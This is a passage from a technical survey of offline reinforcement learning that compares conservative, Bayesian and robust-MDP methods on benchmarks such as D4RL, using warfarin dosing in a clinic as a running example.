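over at most five steps, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary target. Larger values give more weight to what actually happened after the recorded actions. In the clinic, half of the patients who received a small cut at a high INR ended up in range. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the average target for these transitions is $0.9\,(0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.585$ instead of 0.72.

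The learned value is that of a mixture policy, which follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. This pulls estimates towards values that the data supports, so a weaker penalty can suffice. But it also biases them towards the behaviour policy, which hurts performance when that policy is poor.

Kim and Oh compared CQL and CPQL on 200,000 transitions from a Walker2d policy with a score of 20. They gave both methods the same penalty weight, $\alpha = 5$.

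| Policy | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 20 | 193 |
| CQL | 45.9 | 76 |
| Multi-step targets without penalty, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 0.1 | 439 |
| CPQL, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 63.5 | 130 |
| CPQL, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 81.3 | 174 |
| Fully trained online policy | 100 | 268 |

CQL's value estimates were far too low, and the multi-step learner without a penalty produced estimates that were far too high, so CPQL needed both the penalty and multi-step learning here. On the Walker2d medium dataset with $\lambda = 0.3$, removing the penalty reduced the score from 85.1 to −0.2 and raised the average value estimate to about 400 billion.

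The evidence from the main benchmark is weaker. CPQL averages 83.5 over 15 robot datasets and CQL averages 67.3, but Kim and Oh chose CPQL's settings separately for each dataset from 56 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. The chosen $\alpha$ ranges from 0.1 to 10, whereas 5 and 10 had been typical for CQL. On four datasets the chosen $\lambda$ was 0, which makes CPQL essentially CQL with a different penalty weight. The score still rose from 7.9 to 31.5 on one of them, Hopper's random data, and from 47.0 to 66.6 on another, HalfCheetah's medium data. The multi-step targets can't explain those gains, which must come from the weaker penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$ in both cases) or from other differences between the implementations.

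### Conformal calibration of the penalty

A single penalty weight treats all states alike, although some have thousands of records and others have none. UNIQ, which is based on IQL, makes the expectile depend on the state. It trains three value networks at each of three expectile levels and measures their disagreement $\sigma(s)$ at the middle level. Because the scale of $\sigma$ differs between tasks, UNIQ calibrates it with 20% of the data that it holds out:

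1. For each held-out transition, compute the size of the residual, $|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)|$, where $\bar V$ is the networks' average.
2. Find the threshold $\hat q$ that 90% of these residuals don't exceed.
3. Set $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$ and lower the expectile level as $u(s)$ rises.

With the settings used for most tasks, the level is 0.87 when $u = 0.5$, 0.7 when $u = 1$ and 0.53 when $u = 1.5$. The Q-network's targets also use $\bar V(s') - \kappa\sigma(s')$, which adds a second, more direct penalty.

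The procedure borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error margins from held-out data. It guarantees that a new residual will stay below $\hat q$ with at least 90% probability, provided the new transition comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee doesn't cover states that only the learned policy reaches. It also applies to the residuals, while the penalty depends on the disagreement between networks. Upadhyay acknowledges that the calibration is an overall rescaling and offers no guarantee for individual states.

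UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine datasets, by amounts ranging from 0.1 to 8.1 points. It remained sensitive to $\kappa$, however, as a test with one seed shows:

| Dataset | $\kappa=0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.7 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 45.4 | 47.7 | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 58.1 | 47.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 69.8 |

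On Hopper's medium-replay data, the score difference that led Upadhyay to conclude that calibration is critical comes from $\kappa$, not calibration. The calibrated version scored 59.3 at $\kappa = 0$ but only 13.7 at $\kappa = 1$, where the uncalibrated version scored 16.1.

In another discrepancy, the main results give UNIQ an average of 101.6 over three seeds on the same dataset. If one seed scored 59.3, the other two would have to average about 123, higher than any score in the paper. The main results are labeled "on best", which suggests that they come from the best point during training. That would inflate UNIQ's scores relative to those of methods scored at the end of training.

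### Tuning, and which datasets count

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much configuration choices matter. They trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets, testing up to about 200 configurations of each method per dataset. In 92% of cases, changing the configuration made more difference than changing the random seed. With the original authors' recommended settings, BCQ scored higher than IQL on the datasets they compared, but IQL scored higher after tuning. A method's best score usually came close to its final level within 25 to 50 trials, although the ranking of methods for continuous actions took longer to settle.

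CQL was one of the two weakest methods for continuous actions, but it came third of five on Atari games. Omi and colleagues suspected an error in their own version and ran the original code on their data, with similar results. First place for continuous actions went to ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time. On Atari, the best method was cloning restricted to the better recorded episodes. (These scores aren't comparable with those from D4RL, because a score of 1 means matching the average return of the dataset. A perfect copy of mediocre data would therefore get full marks.)

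The choice of datasets can also change which method comes first. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 datasets with continuous actions. A method other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of draws of ten datasets and about 15% of draws of twenty. By searching through the subsets, they found groups of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, BCQ or Decision Transformer, another imitation-style method, clearly came first. Many published comparisons use about that many datasets.

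The ranking of methods on one source of data was a poor guide to their ranking on another. IQL did best on data from trained policies and BCQ on data from scripted controllers, while ACT did best on human demonstrations, where IQL was much less competitive. Only seven datasets came from people, so the ranking for human data is uncertain. Most of the D4RL scores in the table above are for data from trained policies, so they may not show which method would do best in a clinic, where the data comes from people.

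All these rankings rely on information that a clinic would lack. Ni and colleagues state that they tuned their method by running the trained policies in the true environment, and that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. A clinic that tried 56 settings this way would have to treat patients with 56 different policies and keep the one with the best results.

Developers can in principle choose settings from logged data alone, but studies disagree on how well this works. Qin and colleagues found that current methods of offline evaluation were hardly better than choosing a policy at random. A 2020 study by Paine and colleagues, which Omi and colleagues discuss, trained 2,560 policies on ten control tasks and found that estimating Q-values from the logged data often ranked them well. The studies used different tasks, and Qin and colleagues deliberately used narrow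 data in their NeoRL benchmark, which makes it harder to estimate the value of a policy that acts differently from the one that produced the data.

Even perfect tuning would leave environment shift untested, since D4RL, NeoRL and OGBench normally run each policy in the simulator that produced its data.

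## Experiments on whether conservatism explains the results

Conservative methods usually score higher than unconstrained Q-learning on benchmarks, but the scores don't show why. Two methods typically differ in several ways, e.g. in how they penalise unfamiliar actions, how they turn values into a policy and how often they bootstrap. Some researchers have therefore changed one factor at a time.

### Learning with wrong rewards

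If conservative methods succeed because they find the actions with the highest returns, they should fail when the recorded rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this on the D4RL robot tasks in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. Across these and other tasks, they trained about 16,000 policies with five methods, including CQL, IQL, PSPI (the practical version of Bellman-consistent pessimism) and the related ATAC. PSPI and ATAC have proofs of pessimism. The table gives ATAC's scores, measured with the true rewards.

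| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

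On Hopper's medium data, all three kinds of wrong reward gave better results than the true reward. They also gave much better results than behavior cloning, so imitation of the recorded actions can't explain the results.

Li and colleagues explain the result by what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic learner assigns very low values to anything outside the data, so it avoids actions that would eventually lead there. They prove that, with enough pessimism and data, the learned policy approximately solves

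$$\max_\pi \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d^\pi(s,a) = 0 \ \text{ wherever } \ d^D(s,a) = 0,$$

where $\tilde J$ is the return under the wrong rewards, $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy and $d^D$ is the frequency in the data.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it is upright, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the records contain no fallen robots, so a fall leaves the data. When the rewards are negated, each upright step earns −1 and staying up forever is worth −100. Suppose also that leaving the data is valued at −200, the lowest value that ATAC's settings allow when no reward is below −1. A fall after 200 steps is then worth $-86.6 - 0.134 \times 200 = -113.4$, so the learner selects a policy that stays up even though every upright step is punished. If leaving the data were valued at only −50, the fall would be worth −93.3 and the learner would select a policy that falls.

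Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data has what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the longest recorded episodes tend to have the highest returns. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to how fast the robot runs. With wrong rewards, ATAC did about as well as cloning on HalfCheetah's medium data and much worse on its medium-expert data. Medium-replay data contains many ways to stay upright, so an algorithm needs the true rewards to choose between them.

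Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison between methods. First, Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they changed the rewards, because otherwise a fall would have counted as staying within the data. When they removed the falls but kept the true rewards as a control, ATAC's score on Hopper's medium data barely changed (88.1), but CQL's score on Walker2d's medium data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. CQL scored 2.0 on the same data with zero rewards, so removing the falls is enough to explain its failure there. Second, they chose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward by measuring true scores in the simulator, so some information about the true rewards still reached the learner.

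The bias can also depend on how people record the data. In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues ended each successful episode with a signal that the learner treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed episodes timed out. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with true rewards 82%, and ATAC with wrong rewards 83–92%. They note that without the signal for success, the data would not generally favour success.

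Clinical records could have the opposite bias. If patients who do well soon move to a family doctor, the longest records belong to patients who do badly, and a pessimistic learner may favour doses that keep patients in the clinic. Better reward labels might not correct this. Li and colleagues warn similarly about social biases in data.

The same tendency can make a policy safer. Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe transitions from 16 datasets of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC on the rest without any explicit safety rule. The learned policies stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, but had costs 2.8 to 6 times the limit on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle.

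A high score on Hopper's medium data is therefore weak evidence that a method can use rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend also running benchmarks with wrong rewards, to measure how much of a score comes from the data and the method's pessimism alone.

### From estimated values to a policy

Even when the rewards are right, a policy can do badly because its value estimates are wrong, because it makes poor use of them, or because it chooses badly in states it meets only after training. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* In 15,488 runs across eight environments, they separately varied the amount of data used to train the value network and the policy. If the score rises with more data for the policy but not with more data for the value network, the policy is the bottleneck.

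They used only methods in which the policy doesn't influence the values, so they could derive different policies from identical values in three ways:

- **Weighted cloning** copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher values, as IQL normally does.
- **Constrained maximisation** searches for the action with the highest value but adds an imitation term, as TD3+BC does.
- **Sampling** draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value.

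The table shows average scores with IQL's values. The scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Weighted cloning | Constrained maximisation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| AntMaze, large | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

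Constrained maximisation roughly matched or outperformed weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method. The choice among the three ways of extracting a policy often affected performance more than the choice of value method. In the large AntMaze, however, all three scored zero with a simpler value method.

Weighted cloning can fail to exploit good values. In an earlier example, only 2% of the records contained the better of two actions, and IQL's weights raised its probability to just 6%. With the same values, drawing 100 actions from the cloned policy and taking the one with the highest value would select the better action 87% of the time. Stronger weights are a poor remedy because a few records then dominate. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts as much as 2,981 transitions with weight $e^2$, and Park and colleagues observed severe overfitting in such a case. Weighted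 cloning is also the more cautious method, since its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones. Its lower scores suggest that caution at this step can reduce performance even when the values are useful.

One study let policies trained by IQL on six D4RL tasks continue learning in the simulator. It measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself reached. In many tasks, only the error in the policy's own states fell during this training, and that error also predicted performance best. The study concludes that current methods may already choose well in familiar states and fail mainly in unfamiliar ones. The evidence is partly correlational, and the extra training used the policy's own states, so one would expect error to fall most there. But the conclusion agrees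 with the theory of compounding error in behaviour cloning.

Park and colleagues broadened their data by adding noise to the actions of the expert collecting it, and the learned policies generally improved even though the recorded actions became worse. Li and colleagues, in contrast, warn that diverse data can hurt. The results differ because broader data gives a learner more options, which helps only if the rewards are good enough for it to choose between them. Both findings are relevant to warfarin dosing, where the time a patient spends in the target range is only a substitute for preventing strokes and bleeding.

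Park and colleagues also tested a change that makes a policy less conservative during use. After the policy proposes an action $a$, their method OPEX moves it in the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The Q-network stays fixed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the move. The method improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks. It relies on accurate estimates near the proposed action, and the developers could check their accuracy only because they had a simulator.

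### Long horizons and larger datasets

Park and colleagues (2025) used datasets of up to a billion transitions, which removed most of the problems that conservatism is meant to solve, yet standard methods still did badly on long tasks. Their combination-lock experiment suggested that accumulated bootstrapping errors were a cause. But long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn, because even with perfect values, a single network has to map each state and distant goal to the right immediate action.

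Two comparisons separate these causes. In the first, SAC+BC, a relative of TD3+BC, improved when it bootstrapped less often, with the network size and the rest of the objective unchanged. The second compares two cloned policies on the task with eight cubes. An ordinary one failed completely, while a hierarchical one, in which one network proposes an intermediate goal and another chooses actions to reach it, had some success. Cloning uses no value estimates, so a change to the value penalties could not have produced this gain.

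SHARSA samples several intermediate goals from a cloned policy, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses another cloned policy to reach it. Its value estimates are for the recorded behaviour, so it never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the data. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks. Replacing its value estimates with IQL's, which are for better behaviour than was recorded, did not improve the results.

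Park and colleagues also tried nine changes that don't alter the horizon, including larger networks, Transformers, ten Q-networks instead of two, penalties on large weights and five times as much training. Some helped a simulated humanoid walk through a maze, but none worked as well overall as shortening the horizon. Some untested combination might still work, and they didn't test methods that learn a model of the environment.

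*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon changes the learning problem and can irreversibly lose information. In the small clinic, for example, a learner that scored each decision only by the next test would value a small and a large dose increase equally, no matter how many records it had, because it would not account for how hard a high INR is to correct later. Bootstrapping from a value estimate at the end of each shortened segment avoids this only if the estimate is accurate.

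### The symmetry of pessimism

Pessimism might also affect how a policy behaves in situations that differ from those in the data. Weltevrede and colleagues studied this in July 2026 with a simulated two-joint arm. The arm's shoulder sits on the edge of a circle, and the arm has to reach the centre. They train the network with the shoulder at four positions 90 degrees apart, then test it at other positions. The task differs between positions only by a rotation, so the correct values are symmetric.

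To isolate the effect of pessimism, they trained a network to reproduce values that they had made too low on purpose. They proved two theorems for this setting:

- Suppose the pessimistic values are the same in states that are rotations of each other, and the best action leads the others by a wide enough margin. An infinitely wide network will then very probably act optimally at the new positions, however far the values are below the true ones.
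- In some problems, a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric set of values gives optimal behaviour at the training positions and is guaranteed to fail at new ones. A far more pessimistic but symmetric set gives optimal behaviour at both.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose uneven penalties make the best action's lead over the second-best 1.0 at one training position and 0.1 at the next. A network that continues this trend will estimate a lead of −0.8 at a third position and choose the wrong action. If the lead is 100 at both training positions, the network will estimate 100 at the third as well and choose the best action.

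The table gives average returns over 50 runs with ordinary finite networks. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate of a value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

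More pessimism hurt performance unless it was symmetric, in which case it helped. The return of 0.23 overstates the effect on generalisation, because that network also failed at the training positions. The fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is clearer evidence, since performance in training stayed high.

In real offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on which states and actions the data covers, and it is rarely symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and tried two ways of enforcing the symmetry. In the first, they trained the policy on rotated copies of the recorded states, much as Pomerleau trained ALVINN on shifted images. In the second, they added a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy.

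| Data | No rotation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The results for CQL were similar. The experiment rules out the general claim that strong pessimism prevents a policy from generalising to new situations. However, it covers one simple task with a symmetry that the developers knew in advance. A clinic can't assume that warfarin affects two groups of patients in the same way, and if the effects differ, enforcing symmetry between the groups would introduce errors.

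### Averaging over plausible environments

NEUBAY, which Ni and colleagues normally train without a penalty, is based on a Bayesian principle. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments that are consistent with the data, and $J_M(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. Many conservative methods can be understood as preparing for the worst of these environments. A Bayesian method instead assigns each environment a probability given the data, written $P(M \mid D)$, and maximises the average return:

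$$\text{conservative: } \max_\pi \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi), \qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(\cdot\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The Bayesian policy has memory. It can therefore work out during use which environment it is probably in and change its behaviour.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls. Arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the data contains only pulls of this arm. Their reward models disagreed about ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0, so a strong enough penalty makes the learner pull arm 0 every time. It then earns 50 on average, whatever arm 1 pays.

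Suppose a learner considers every payout probability for arm 1 equally likely. A simple adaptive policy pulls arm 1 ten times and stays with it if at least six of those pulls pay out.

| Payout probability of arm 1 | Always arm 0 | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| Average over all probabilities | 50 | 60.2 |

The adaptive policy can lose about 5 and gain up to 50. Most of the advantage comes from being able to observe rewards during use and reverse a bad choice. The learner in the theoretical dispute over pessimism could not do this, because it had to pick one arm permanently.

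Larger problems require a learned model of the environment. NEUBAY trains the policy on simulated sequences, each generated by one of its 100 models, drawn at random. Earlier methods usually kept such sequences short because model errors build up from step to step. Ni and colleagues found that short sequences cause a different problem once the penalty is removed. After $k$ simulated steps, the learner bootstraps from its own estimate, which enters the target with weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. An overestimate of 100 therefore adds 95 to the target after five steps but only 0.6 after 512.

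NEUBAY continues a predicted sequence until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of sequence length was between 64 and 512 steps. Stopping earlier, at the 90th percentile of these differences in the dataset, reduced the average score on the D4RL robots from 80.1 to 22.5. The models also needed layer normalisation, because without it the predicted states soon grew without limit.

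NEUBAY achieved the best average score so far on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its overall averages were lower than those of the best conservative methods. (For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison includes only methods that learn a model.)

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
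| Adroit, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and on five of seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 54, while the best conservative method scored 111. A clinic's data is probably closer to narrow data from competent people than to the other kinds.

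The experiments are weaker evidence for adaptation than for long simulated sequences. A version of NEUBAY without memory can't adapt during use, yet it scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots and 66.8 on the NeoRL robots, where it did better than the full method. Memory was crucial only in AntMaze, where removing it lowered the average over the four tasks with any success from 43.2 to 1.3. NEUBAY is also somewhat cautious. It stops simulating where the models are too uncertain, and it mixes in recorded data in a proportion that Ni and colleagues tuned for each dataset. They describe using a large share of recorded data as a softer way to limit reliance on the model.

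### Policies that can adapt after release

In September 2026, Ni and colleagues extended this into a general argument in a position paper. Most offline methods aim to produce a final policy, but developers now often keep training policies after the initial stage, for example by fine-tuning a language model or a robot's policy. Ni and colleagues argue that offline learning should then produce a good starting point for improvement, which requires a policy with memory that can explore uncertain actions and correct itself when they fail. A strongly conservative policy gives unlogged actions almost no probability, so later training may rarely try them and never discover that some are good. As evidence, Ni and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning mostly made language models use existing behaviours more often and rarely produced new ones.

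They also discuss the opposing view that conservatism should remain the default, because value estimates outside the data are unreliable and mistakes in high-stakes uses have serious consequences. They reply that a policy can be moderately cautious and still adapt, and that developers can adjust how cautious it is during use. The NEUBAY paper itself suggests restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.

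Even with this reply, the first deployment remains the difficult case. If each pull in the bandit is a patient, the adaptive policy gives ten people a treatment that has no records in the log. If the treatment never works, five more of them fail to benefit than would have under the old treatment, and returning a patient to the previous dose doesn't undo a serious bleed. The average of 60.2 also assumes that all payout probabilities are equally likely, which is far too optimistic if clinicians avoided a dose because they had good reason to think it was harmful.

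Memory can be useful without such experiments. Two patients with the same INR may respond differently to warfarin, and a policy that remembers their responses to ordinary doses can tell them apart without prescribing unusual ones. Researchers have mostly not tested whether offline training produces policies that do this well, since few benchmarks measure improvement during use. Ni and colleagues propose measuring returns over several consecutive episodes, in environments that match the data and in ones that have changed since it was collected.

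## Worst-case training and tests in changed environments

Developers can prepare for environment shift, such as a move to the heart-valve clinic, by training a policy for the worst environment within a chosen range. They can also train as usual and then measure how much worse the policy performs when they change the environment.

### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible environments, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest return in the worst of them:

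$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi),$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. The set usually surrounds a nominal environment, here the one that produced the logged data. The backup changes in only one place. Instead of the average value of the next state, it uses the lowest average that the set allows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V(s')\big].$$

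Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10 and with probability 0.1 to a state worth 0. The ordinary average is 9. If the set allows 0.1 of the probability to move, then in the worst case it moves from the good state to the bad one, and the average falls to $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$.

The amount of probability that moves is called the total variation distance, and the largest amount allowed is the radius of the set. Many theorists use the KL divergence instead, which gives the same change a size of 0.044. The choice matters because a KL set never includes outcomes that are impossible in the nominal environment. In the small clinic, a small raise never leads to a high INR, so a KL set around that clinic excludes patients for whom small raises overshoot, however large its radius, while a total variation set includes them.

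### A separate set for each state and action

The backup above takes the minimum for one state and action at a time. This is correct only if the environment can be at its worst for every state-action pair at once, a property called rectangularity. The learner can then work backwards from the last decision, as in an ordinary MDP. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* that without such structure the problem can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

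The disadvantage is that real changes tend to affect many states together. Suppose a treatment works only if two steps both succeed, and there are two kinds of patient. In one kind the steps succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, and in the other with 0.9 and 0.7. The treatment works for 63% of patients of either kind. A rectangular set also includes a patient for whom both steps succeed with probability 0.7, which gives 49%. No such patient exists, but worst-case training can reject a good treatment because of this case.

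### The radius

We can add a second action to the example that leads to a state worth 7.5 under any change. With a radius of 0.1, the first action has a worst-case value of 8, so the learner chooses it. If the real change moves 0.3 of the probability, the first action is worth only 6, and the learner loses 1.5 because the radius was too small. With a radius of 0.2, the first action has a worst-case value of 7, so the learner chooses the second. If nothing changes, it again loses 1.5, because the radius was too large.

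The effect of a small radius also compounds over long episodes. A robot that falls with probability 0.01 per step has a 37% chance of staying upright for 100 steps. If a radius of 0.01 raises the probability of a fall to 0.02 at every step, that chance drops to 13%. A total variation radius of 1, the maximum, gives every action the value of the worst state, so the learner cannot rank the actions.

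A clinic can't determine the right radius from the old records, because they contain no information about later changes. It would have to base the radius on other evidence, such as how much patients' responses have differed between hospitals or between years.

### Scarce data and a changed world

With logged data, the nominal environment is an estimate. Suppose the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 come from 100 records. By the inequality used earlier for bandits, the 95% confidence width for the average value is 1.36. A learner that guards against both the sampling error and a change of 0.1 should value the action at $9 - 1 - 1.36 = 6.64$. With 10,000 records, the width is 0.14 and the value is 7.86. More records bring this value closer to 8 but never to 9, because they reduce the sampling error but not the possible change.

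*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) turns this into an algorithm for KL sets and proves a guarantee for it. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, does the robust backup and then subtracts a penalty for scarce data. The penalties of ordinary pessimism don't carry over, because the worst-case value over a KL set depends on the probabilities in a nonlinear way. Rare outcomes are a particular problem. If an action causes a bleed in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 records of it contain no bleed. Every distribution in a KL set around the estimated probabilities then gives a bleed zero probability. The penalty is therefore larger when the smallest estimated probability is small.

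Let the data consist of $K$ episodes with $H$ decisions each, in an environment with $S$ states and rewards between 0 and 1. Write $J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)$ for the lowest return of $\pi$ in the set, $\rho$ for the KL radius and $\pi^\star$ for the policy with the best worst-case return. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi^\star) - J_{\mathcal{U}}(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{H^2}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C_{\text{rob}}}{P_{\min}\,K}},$$

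once $K$ exceeds a minimum that depends on the rarest events in the data. Here $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability on the path of $\pi^\star$ in the logged environment. $C_{\text{rob}}$ is a clipped concentrability coefficient that compares the data with the occupancy of $\pi^\star$ in every environment in the set. If $\pi^\star$ reaches some state in 1% of visits in the old environment but in 5% in another member of the set, the data has to contain enough records for the 5%. A larger set thus usually demands broader data, though still not coverage of every policy.

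The policy's real return is at least $J_{\mathcal{U}}(\hat\pi)$ if the deployed environment belongs to the set, so the bound gives a floor on return there but not in environments outside the set. As with ordinary pessimism, the formula is of little use for planning a study. With 10 decisions, 10 states, a coefficient of 2, $\rho = P_{\min} = 0.1$ and a permitted loss of 1, it requires 200 million episodes before constant factors are included.

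Shi and Chi also prove lower bounds. For large radii, around $\ln(1/P_{\min})$, no algorithm can reduce the data requirement by more than a factor of about $H^2$. For radii below about $1/H$, the gap between the bounds is much wider. The guarantee gets worse without limit as $\rho$ goes to zero. But the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP, so the formula probably overstates the difficulty there. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the combination of robust backups and penalties to two-player games, with matching lower bounds for several of the quantities involved.

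### Pessimism as a shrinking uncertainty set

With 100 records, an ordinary pessimistic learner lowers the value of 9 by 1.36. By the same arithmetic, moving 0.136 of the probability to the bad state lowers the value by exactly the same amount. The penalty therefore acts like an uncertainty set with a radius of 0.136 that contains the environments consistent with the records.

Panaganti and colleagues built on this idea with an offline method that uses only robust backups, with no separate penalty. The radius of the uncertainty set shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the log. They chose the radius so that the set contains the logged environment with high probability. When it does, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value there. The data only have to cover one good policy. Their proof requires more data than the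 best known method by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, but they believe a finer analysis would reduce this factor.

The robust method was tested on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid where the player may slip into holes. Half of the recorded actions were optimal and half were random. Ordinary value iteration had not found the optimal policy after 100,000 samples, while the robust method needed about 4,000, similar to existing pessimistic methods. When the data covered all state-action pairs equally, ordinary value iteration also found the optimal policy, with fewer samples than the robust method.

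None of this protects the player if the ice later becomes more slippery. For FrozenLake, the formula gives a total variation radius of 0.4 after 100 records of a pair and 0.04 after 10,000. Suppose the new ice moves 0.1 of the probability. The set contains this change as long as there are fewer than 1,600 records, but only because the estimate for the old ice is still uncertain. More data from the old ice shrinks the set until it excludes the change. The radius for a later change has to stay fixed however many records there are, so a learner needs to allow separately for estimation error and for later changes, which Blanchet and colleagues call double pessimism.

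### Old data from a shifted environment

After the change, a clinic can collect new records but must decide what to do with the old ones. Two theoretical papers from 2026 answer this question for learners that can also act in the new environment.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, assume that the learner knows a bound $\nu$ on the change, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new transition probabilities of a pair. With $N$ old episodes and $K$ new ones, their learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

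$$H\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}{K}},\;\; H\nu + \sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C + K/A}}\right\},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The coefficient $C$ compares the best policy's occupancy in the new environment with the behaviour policy's in the old one, so it reflects policy-induced shift and environment shift together. The first term uses the new data alone. The second uses everything, which reduces the sampling error but adds a bias of $H\nu$ that no amount of old data removes.

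With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 decisions, $C = 2$, 100,000 old episodes and 1,000 new ones, the terms in the brackets are 0.2 and $5\nu + 0.014$, ignoring constants. The old data helps if $\nu$ is below 0.037, which corresponds to a change that moves less than 2% of the probability. With 100,000 new episodes, the limit falls to about 0.002. Old data is therefore most valuable soon after a change, provided the change is small.

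The bound on the change has to come from outside the data. Wu and colleagues cite a result for bandits that, without a known bound, no method can be guaranteed to do better than one that ignores the old data. They also propose a method for learners that lack a bound.

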